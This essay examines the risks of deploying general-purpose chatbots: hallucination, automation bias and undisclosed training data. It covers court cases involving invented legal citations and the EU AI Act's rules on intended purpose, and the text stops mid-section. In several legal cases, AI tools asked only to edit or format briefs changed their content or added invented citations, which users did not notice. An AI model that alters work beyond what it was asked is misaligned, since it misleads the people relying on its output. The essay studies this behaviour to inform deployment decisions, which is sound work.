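# Hallucination, automation bias and undisclosed training data: judging whether to deploy a general-purpose chatbot

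## The three risks and how they combine

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational system that runs on a large language model and that its maker offers for many tasks, such as drafting letters, summarising reports and answering questions about parking permits. The provider is the company that makes and supplies the chatbot or the model inside it. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, hospital or town council, that puts the chatbot to use among its staff, customers or citizens. Some chatbots have more than one provider, as when a firm builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model.

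Deploying a general-purpose chatbot carries three risks. The chatbot sometimes makes false statements in the same assured tone as true ones. People act on those statements without checking them. And unless the provider has published the details, nobody outside it knows what the model was trained on. The deployer has to decide whether to use the chatbot, for which tasks and with which checks, and an auditor, councillor or judge may later have to say whether that decision was sound. The deployer and the reviewer both need some estimate of how often the chatbot will be wrong at the task, and how often people will catch its errors before they do damage.

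### Where an answer comes from

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how developers build these systems. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple processing units. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. A language model is trained at this stage mostly to predict the next word. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The developer then combines the model with other components, such as a chat window, filters and web access, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. When a user types a question, the model produces an answer piece by piece from its weights and whatever text the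 system has placed in its input.

An answer can therefore draw on three sources, and it pays to keep them apart:

- Training data is the text and other material from which the model learned before anyone deployed it. The model does not look anything up there when it answers. What it learned survives only in the weights.
- Retrieval fetches documents at the time of the question, from the web or from a collection that the deployer has chosen, and adds them to the model's input.
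- The prompt is the user's own text: the question, and anything the user pastes in with it.

A deployer can read the retrieved documents and, subject to privacy rules, the prompts, but it can read the training data only if the provider allows it. The user sees one fluent answer and, without references, cannot tell which of these sources each sentence is based on.

The sources can also disagree. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, describing it as a country on the east coast, above New York. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the coast, and adds a population of two million. It has the correct information in its input but follows the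 user's false premise.

### False to the text, or false to the world

The usual term for an error like Freedstadt is hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In its example, the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one author's doctoral dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong. Bengio and colleagues judge that such failures have become less likely as models have improved, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, still find them in the leading models.

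Researchers have judged "false" by several standards, though. Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any text that the source document does not support, even if the text is true. As models took on open questions with no source document, the term spread to fluent content that is wrong about the world. Two specialists can therefore disagree about the same answer. For example, a model might be given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a specialist in factual questions may not, because it is true.

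An answer can fail in two ways. It can contradict the text that the user or the retrieval system supplied, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls a faithfulness hallucination, or it can contradict the world, which is a factuality hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of the first without the second, in which the supplied text gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is the correct year but contradicts the text. The answer is an error for someone who wanted a faithful summary of the document, perhaps to find the mistakes in it.

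The opposite case probably matters more to a public body. If the retrieval collection contains last year's leaflet, the chatbot can reproduce it perfectly and still misinform the resident. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state what counts as the truth for the task, what part of it the model can access, and which source prevails when sources conflict. They wrote this for benchmark designers, but it is sensible advice for deployers too, who otherwise cannot mark an answer right or wrong.

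*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which an answer is a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the input or the training data. A model whose training data ended in September 2023, when asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, might name Tokyo in 2021. That answer is out of date, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. A description of the unusual collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist would be one.

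The distinction is useful to a developer because the two errors need different fixes. Newer information would correct the Olympics answer, while the bookshop answer requires a model that admits ignorance. The distinction is less useful to a deployer, because an outdated answer still misleads the person who receives it, and nobody can apply the test without knowing what the training data contained. Bang and colleagues had this problem too, so they drew test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have learned from it, and asked about things they had made up. The broader definition is more useful to a deployer: a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that the chatbot presents as fact, with "false" measured against whatever the task treats as authoritative.

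### Automation bias, from the cockpit onwards

The habit of acting on such statements unchecked is older than chatbots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how human judgement changes when a machine monitors a situation and recommends what to do. They focused mainly on aviation because airlines had automated much of the flight deck to reduce human error. They named the problem automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. A 2024 paper on hiring, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quotes their formal definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

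Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a clerk copies an incorrect deadline from the chatbot into a letter. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a clerk asks the chatbot to check an application for missing documents and overlooks one that it failed to list. Omission errors are easy to forget with chatbots because there is no false sentence to point to afterwards.

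Skitka's *Automation*, the final report to NASA on her work with Mosier, describes an experiment that shows both. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events, and for six others it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations.

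Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it. They gained roughly eleven on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost roughly six on the twelve where it was wrong. The aid improved the average but created errors that people working alone hardly ever made. The participants were students at a desk and the aid was crude, but the pattern also appeared in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

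In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias among novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They linked it to attention, since people doing several tasks at once look less often at the one a machine seems to be handling. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt screened 13,821 papers for *Automation bias* (2011) and kept 74, concentrating on health care. They found that the bias was affected by workload, task complexity, time pressure, and the user's trust in the system and experience of the task.

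The reviews differ on the value of training. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, whereas Goddard and colleagues list training among the ways to mitigate it, along with making users accountable and presenting information instead of a recommendation. They can both be right if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. A deployer that relies only on staff training should still be concerned about automation bias.

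It is unclear how far this applies to a council's chatbot. Goddard and colleagues considered the effect fairly robust across fields, but *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* points out that evidence from public administration was missing until recently. A paragraph of confident prose is also a different kind of output from a warning light, and many people suspect that it makes the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats that suspicion as plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

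### Over-reliance

Over-reliance and automation bias are worth separating, although writers often use the terms interchangeably and Goddard and colleagues define one by the other. Over-reliance means relying on the chatbot more than its accuracy at the task warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behaviour, whatever people feel about the machine. Skitka's study supports this, because the students in it underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, but still followed most of its bad recommendations.

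Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list others: people want to save time, the interface offers no natural point to pause, or the organisation treats the system as an authority. A caseworker with sixty letters to answer by five o'clock may already know that she should check each one, so asking her to be more sceptical will not help much. Giving her fewer letters might leave her time to check them.

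The definition also ties over-reliance to a task. Accepting answers unchecked may be reasonable when people use the chatbot to correct spelling but reckless when they use it to check who qualifies for housing benefit. This is a problem for general-purpose chatbots because good performance at the tasks people try first can create what Ibrahim and colleagues call an "illusion of universal competence". People can also rely on a chatbot too little. If they ignore a system that is more accurate than they are, they lose the benefit of it, so a deployer who frightens staff away from a useful tool has also made a mistake.

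### How the risks feed each other

Suppose a resident asks her town's chatbot how long she has to contest a parking fine. The chatbot answers thirty days, but the town's limit is fourteen. She writes on the twentieth day and finds that she has lost the right to object. The false answer harms her only because she relies on it without checking the limit printed on the back of the fine.

That makes the basic arithmetic a multiplication. The error rate is the share of answers, for a given task, that contain at least one false statement that matters. The acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that users act on or pass on uncorrected. Then:

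false answers acted on = number of questions × error rate × acceptance rate

If 1,000 residents ask a chatbot about fines and 5% of the answers are wrong, 50 residents get a wrong answer. If 60% of them act on it, 30 people act on false information. Halving either rate halves that number. A deployer who knows only the error rate, the figure providers' benchmarks come closest to, still needs to know how often residents act on wrong answers.

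The factors may also affect each other. Bengio and colleagues report that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A chatbot that gets the first twenty questions right gives its user little reason to check the twenty-first, so a lower error rate could raise the acceptance rate and lose part of the gain.

Training data matters because the error rate is an average, and errors are not spread evenly. They depend partly on how often a fact appeared in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint behind the article by Kalai and colleagues, argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a freshly pre-trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) analyses a related tendency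 to favour an answer that was common in the training data even when the prompt points to a rarer one. A chatbot could get a town's fourteen-day limit wrong for both reasons if the limit appears on only one page of the town's website and hundreds of other towns allow thirty days.

Someone who could inspect the training data might be able to predict this error. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts how often particular phrases occur in RedPajama, a public training corpus, and compares the counts with where hallucinations appeared. Nobody outside the provider can do this for an undisclosed corpus, so the town cannot tell in advance that the chatbot is weak on fines and perhaps strong on passports. It also cannot tell residents which answers to double-check, so they have to check everything or, more likely, will check nothing. The town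 can still test the chatbot with its own questions about fines before launch. Without that test, it will learn about the thirty days from the resident who missed her deadline.

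## What the failures look like in use

The town in the parking-fine example is imaginary, but courts, tribunals and journalists have documented many real cases like it. In some, a chatbot misstated a rule, perhaps because the rule had changed. In others, it cited a source that does not exist, or cited a real source for something that source does not contain. In still others, the user misunderstood what the tool did and skipped a check she thought it had made. Several cases involve more than one of these failures.

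### Wrong and outdated rules

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, a Canadian whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and then applied, but Air Canada refused because it did not grant the reduction after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which gave the correct rule.

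British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and that a customer has no reason to think one part of the site is more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

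Moffatt's conversation was shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decision does not identify the technology the airline used, so the case is weak evidence about large language models. It is better evidence about how customers behave and who has to pay when a chatbot is wrong. Few grieving people would click through to check an answer that seems clear. The airline's staff knew the rule and could probably have found the error by asking the chatbot about bereavement fares before any customer did.

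New York City's MyCity chatbot made more mistakes, on a wider range of subjects. The city launched it in October 2023, built on Microsoft's technology, to answer business owners' questions using more than 2,000 pages of official information. In March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that in its tests the chatbot had wrongly answered that New York law allows landlords to turn away tenants who pay with rental assistance, employers to take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops to refuse cash.

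The answer about cash may have been based on an outdated rule, since the city began requiring shops to accept cash in 2020. The rules on tips and rental assistance are much older, so this does not explain the answers about them. A shop owner who asks whether she can refuse cash presumably does not know the rule, so she is unlikely to notice a wrong answer. The city's own inspectors and lawyers would have noticed if someone had given them a list of questions to try.

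The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings around it. In January 2026, almost two years after The Markup's report, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he intended to shut the chatbot down. He called it functionally unusable and put its cost at around half a million dollars.

A chatbot can also harm people who don't use it. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a man is suing Google for defamation in Delaware Superior Court over the output of its AI. In July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the suit, which allows the case to continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

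### Invented sources

In October 2026 the High Court in London heard a challenge to a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecuting body in England and Wales, to continue prosecuting a child. The prosecutor's written record of the decision cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that no such case exists. The prosecutor said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision. The child's lawyers replied that the principles in her record did not come from that case either.

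The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but held that it did not affect the outcome. A document can cite a fictitious source and still state the law correctly. For the judges, the question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and they rejected the criticisms of those principles.

The court did not explain where *R v J* came from, so it is not proven to be a chatbot error. People are likely to suspect one because in July 2026 the same service admitted putting hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that there were two. The errors were discovered before the hearing, and the judge found that they did not affect the judgment.

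The opposing lawyer has good reason to look up every case cited in a court filing. The record of a prosecutor's decision may not be checked this way until somebody challenges the decision. Most of what a council writes, such as file notes and letters refusing a permit, is more like the prosecutor's record.

Governments have made the same mistake in court filings. In November 2026 the High Court of Madhya Pradesh criticised the Indian state's government for relying on a Supreme Court ruling that does not exist. According to Bar & Bench's *Madhya Pradesh High Court slams State for citing fictitious case law*, the ruling appeared in the government's reply to a petition, and the court warned against such "reckless practices". *MP High Court Pulls Up State For Citing Fake, AI-Generated Judgment* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that the court had expected the office of the Advocate General, the state's chief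 lawyer, to verify its filings.

Adding reviewers does not help if each relies on the others. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described how one memorandum passed through three lawyers. A new lawyer in a New York office, who played some role in preparing the memorandum, used AI. The senior lawyer who supervised her did not read the cases cited in it and then asked a local lawyer to sign and file it. He did not read the cases either. The memorandum contained at least eight invented citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

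The judge criticised the senior lawyer for dismissing the new one instead of treating the mistake as a lesson. He ordered one of the two remaining lawyers to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group. Both had signed off on work that a quick search, requiring no understanding of AI, would have shown to be unreliable.

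The consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that penalises people on benefits who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. He found that the report also cited other academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

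Deloitte's reviewers could have caught these errors before delivery, and the department's staff before publication. They probably read the report for its argument, as most people would, and did not look up the references. Rudge knew the field well enough to find one of them implausible. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model and listed 127 sources where the original had 141. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. That may be true, but a reader who has found a dozen false references has good reason to doubt the rest of the report.

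### Real sources, misreported

An error is harder to find when the cited source exists, as in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief that they had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the other side pointed out invented citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted that they had not verified the citations, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version.

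The lawyers corrected the brief largely by deleting quotation marks. Will (2026) explains in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that the false descriptions of the cases remained. The new brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest, such as company directors) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisation they serve. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle. The lawyers nevertheless insisted in a further letter that their authorities were real and supported their arguments, and they complained that the other side had gone to the judge without talking to them first.

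Anyone with access to a legal database can confirm in under a minute that *Perconti* exists, but they have to read it to find out that it does not support the sentence in the brief. Staff who are told to "check the sources" may confirm only that the sources exist, and a chatbot that links to real documents will pass that check nearly every time. With a council's own leaflets, too, the sentence above the link could be wrong even though the link works and the leaflet is current.

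The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, held that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to verify to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool Perplexity Enterprise. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal (Brinsa, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, 2026). In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

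Other lawyers have treated invented law as a typographical error. A prosecutor in Nevada County, California, cited three fabricated cases and blamed "scrivener's errors", meaning a clerk's copying mistakes. *California Courts Send Clear Message* (Toral, Bac and Soholt, 2026) describes the California Supreme Court's unanimous decision in the case as a turning point. Someone who thinks the error is typographical will correct the typing and leave the substance alone, as happened in Delaware.

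### Mistaken beliefs about the tool

A homeowner in Carson, California, sued the insurer State Farm and others after fire and then water damaged her house. A lawyer on State Farm's side used an AI tool called Irys to help prepare filings. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that the lawyer later confirmed seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings. The filings also misstated case titles and included quotations that did not appear in the cited cases.

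She believed that Irys was part of her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal research service, and that it "performed an internal cite check", so she did not knowingly skip the checking. Irys was not part of the subscription. Her lead counsel did not know she had used AI, so he could not correct her mistake. The homeowner's lawyers found the errors by looking up the cases.

State Farm's law firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database. A Los Angeles judge ordered an attorney to pay $999.99, and Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that one cent more would have required the court to notify the State Bar of California.

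Automation bias only partly explains this case. The lawyer knew that citations needed checking, so a warning that AI makes mistakes might not have changed what she did, but one sentence explaining that Irys did not check citations against Westlaw might have. Council staff could just as easily assume that a chatbot carrying the council's logo searches the current by-laws, or that someone in the legal department has approved its answers.

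A chatbot can also change a document's content when someone asks it only to edit. Lawyers in a Connecticut Supreme Court case drafted a brief, then used ChatGPT to help with organisation, formatting and the word limit. Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity, LLC v. MacGregor* (2026) quotes their explanation that the tool had "intuitively made changes to the brief", which they did not notice before filing. At the law firm Buchalter, a senior associate did his own research and then had an AI tool review and polish the result, but the tool added invented citations (JDJournal, 2025). Another lawyer introduced an incorrect citation into an expert's declaration by asking AI to format it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025).

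A language model that shortens a paragraph writes a new one, and any sentence in it may differ from the original. People who had done the thinking themselves and wanted only tidier prose had reason to feel safe, and many organisations are likely to approve editing first because it seems harmless. Word processors have long had a function for comparing two versions line by line, which would reveal the changes.

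### Harm without a clear falsehood

A chatbot's answer can contribute to harm even when it is hard to point to a false statement in it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an American hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations in the medical sense, and spent three weeks in hospital.

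The doctors could not obtain the man's conversation with the chatbot. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been correct for a use other than the man's. A pharmacist would have asked what he wanted it for, but he does not seem to have consulted one. He had studied nutrition at college and regarded the diet as a personal experiment.

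This is careful clinical evidence of the poisoning but weaker evidence about the chatbot, because the chatbot's actual words are missing. It also concerns an old model. The same problem still applies to newer systems, because a person who asks a short question may not mention their purpose, even when that purpose makes the answer dangerous.

A business case from March 2026 involved much more money. The South Korean games publisher Krafton had bought a studio for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio met revenue targets. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton's chief executive followed guidance from ChatGPT in breaching the agreement, as Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* explains. The problem was over-reliance, which a reviewer could miss entirely when checking the chat records for false statements.

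### What followed in court

Penalties for invented or misreported law vary widely. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Earlier, in a case against State Farm, two law firms had to pay more than $30,000, the Latin Times reports. A retired judge overseeing the dispute had twice found AI-generated citations in their briefs.

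At the other extreme, the judge in the Buchalter case imposed no sanction. He called the firm's conduct careless but credited it for reporting the problem quickly and tightening its rules. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge sitting in Delaware, also declined to punish a lawyer who had failed to properly review erroneous legal arguments drafted by generative AI before filing them, but warned him that another AI mistake in the case might lead to sanctions.

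These judges were assessing the lawyers' conduct, including how they responded when caught, so the size of a fine is a poor guide to the harm. The other side's lawyers may spend days looking for cases that do not exist, and their client may have to pay for that time. The more useful lesson for a deployer is probably that it helps to correct errors promptly and completely. Buchalter's lawyers did so and escaped a sanction, while the Delaware lawyers' partial correction gave the judge a further reason for concern.

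### How many cases there are, and what the count omits

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the best-known database of such incidents. It collects court and tribunal decisions from around the world in which the judge found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. In August 2026 it contained 1,922 cases, most of them American, according to CalMatters. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported in June that about 60% of the cases involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers.

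The database depends on what judges write down and publish. In 2025 the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, described the known decisions as probably a small part of the total. Many false citations are never mentioned in a decision, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings generally do not appear on Westlaw. The June figures fit that explanation, with about 720 cases from federal courts and only 340 from state courts, although state courts handle far more litigation.

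Some entries in any such collection also rest on an inference that AI caused the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) lists six decisions from one day in March in which courts noted false citations or quotations. All six looked like unchecked AI output, but according to the post, a person could have made the errors without AI. The same doubt applies to *R v J*.

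A larger problem is that the count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many of those were accurate. If two councils' chatbots each made only one error, but one had answered 200 questions and the other 200,000, their error rates would be 0.5% and 0.0005%. Newspaper stories about the two errors might still read much the same. For the same reason, a rising number of court cases does not mean that chatbots are getting worse. More lawyers may be using them, or more judges may be checking citations. Error rates have to come from tests in which someone counts the correct answers too.

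The cases cannot provide an acceptance rate either. An error enters the database only if the user misses it, someone else catches it and a judge writes about it. The database therefore leaves out errors that lawyers delete before filing and errors that nobody ever notices. It probably also over-represents invented sources, because these are so easy to prove. Misreported sources like *Perconti* may be much more common than the published cases suggest.

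## Stating what the chatbot is for

A deployer has to say what the chatbot is for before anyone can measure its error rate or judge whether it is safe enough, because both depend on the task. This is awkward with a general-purpose chatbot, which its maker sells for almost everything. The same product will draft a newsletter, summarise a meeting and give an opinion on a housing claim. A mistake about the claim could leave a family unable to pay its rent, whereas a mistake in the newsletter is only embarrassing.

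### What counts as a purpose in law

Many of the rules in the European Union's AI Act depend on a system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that use. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

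Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of the chatbot outside its intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It need not involve bad intent. A clerk who is using the chatbot to write a letter and also asks it for an appeal deadline is misusing it if the provider supplied it only for drafting.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI system only by its capability "to serve a variety of purposes", so the definition does not help a deployer choose one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left all four of these definitions unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

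How heavily the law regulates a system depends partly on its purpose. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those intended for listed uses such as selecting job applicants or deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits.

Medical device law has worked in a similar way for much longer. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a competitor's claim that BioSemi had to certify its system for recording electrical activity in the brain as a medical device. The court held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The EU's current regulation on medical devices also excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it, as when a doctor types a diagnosis into a word processor. American regulators look at the firm's "objective intent", which they can infer from a product's design and promotion as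 well as its label.

A rule like the European one gives manufacturers a reason to describe their products vaguely. For AI, however, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as also intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding those uses. Forbidding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples and marketing promote that use.

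Law firms disagree about how many systems this would make high-risk. DLA Piper (2026) reads it as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, which may set "a high bar" for providers. PLMJ, a Portuguese firm, reads the same passage as making general-purpose systems high-risk only in limited cases. The firms probably disagree because they have different expectations of how many providers have excluded the risky uses clearly enough.

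Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, is a hard case. Microsoft calls it a "general-purpose service" for everyday tasks "across any organization" in its transparency note, where it also recommends avoiding uses that could affect someone's legal rights or access to housing, employment or social welfare benefits. The list is fairly clear, but it is advice, and a regulator would also have to look at how Microsoft advertises the product to governments.

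The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published the draft for feedback, so the wording may change in the final version.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk legally counts as its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This rule, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page reproduces as amended, expressly covers general-purpose systems.

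According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the new provider must then run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment, affix the CE mark and register the system. A council that has bought 600 licences for an office assistant cannot do this, because it cannot inspect the model.

The original provider normally has to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. But it does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A council that ignores this restriction could therefore take on the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

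Suppose a council wants to use a general-purpose chatbot to judge benefit claims. If the provider's intended purpose includes that use, the council is the deployer of a high-risk system. It must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, tell the residents concerned that it is using the system, and assess the effect on their fundamental rights. If the provider has excluded that use, the council itself becomes the provider. In both cases, the council has much more to do than if it only let staff draft letters with the chatbot.

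The Omnibus delayed these duties. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, they now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A council that signs a three-year contract now will still be using the chatbot when the duties for benefit claims begin.

A council could also end up in this position unintentionally. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using Copilot to filter job applications, but a company employee screens CVs with it anyway. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rules a potential "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers without realising it. It is unclear whether one employee's unauthorised act would change the tool's purpose for the whole organisation.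 An employer could presumably make a stronger case that it would not if it had written down what the tool was for and had acted when staff used it for something else.

### The assessment that stopped

The Dutch government found it difficult to assess a system without a definite purpose. Its SLM Rijk office negotiates with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services on behalf of public bodies. In 2024 the office completed a data protection assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot and began a broader assessment of other fundamental rights, using a Dutch method called the FRAIA (IAMA in Dutch).

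The AI Act did not require the second assessment, but SLM started it to gain experience with the method because it considered care important when governments use AI. SLM Rijk's memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (December 18, 2024) reports that the method proved less suitable for a general-purpose system. SLM paused the work and planned to look for additional methods and guidance, including from the Commission's AI Office and the Dutch regulator.

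The memo does not explain in detail where the method failed, but the AI Act's list of what a rights assessment must contain suggests the problem. The deployer has to describe the process in which it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the use is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. A council can describe all of this for a chatbot that helps caseworkers with claims for income support. This is much harder for "Copilot in the office", because the process includes all the work of 600 people and the use could affect everyone who lives in the town.

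The second version of the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026) notes that the assessment needs a system with a clearly defined purpose, and that this is usually harder to achieve with general-purpose AI. It refers users to extra guidance in the *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, an explanatory document by Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026). The Dutch interior ministry has also published a *GenAI compliance FAQ* (2026) on roles and risk classes for generative AI. The European Commission plans guidelines with a template for rights assessments, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

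A deployer can assess each use separately without waiting for a better form. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA*, a data protection assessment template for English health organisations, advises them to review different uses because the risk can vary, and says they may decide to assess specific uses separately. A hospital might cover meeting notes in one document and summaries of patients' records in another. The summaries would then get the attention they need, and a problem with them would not delay using the chatbot for meeting notes.

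SLM's memo similarly advises organisations to start thinking about possible uses and to draw up policies for them. It allows existing pilots to continue at a manageable scale, which could mean no full rollout, no high-risk uses and no use aimed at processing personal data.

### The same product, described three ways

The Dutch Algorithm Register is a public website where authorities describe the algorithms they use. Its entries for Microsoft's assistants show how much purpose statements can differ. The quotations here come from the register's machine translations.

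The municipality of Apeldoorn's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*, gives the aim as increasing employees' personal effectiveness when they draft texts or images, summarise texts or use the chatbot "as a digital sparring partner on various topics". Almost any question could fall under "various topics", so a caseworker who uses the chatbot to test her reasoning about a benefit claim seems to be within the stated purpose, although the municipality may not have meant to include that.

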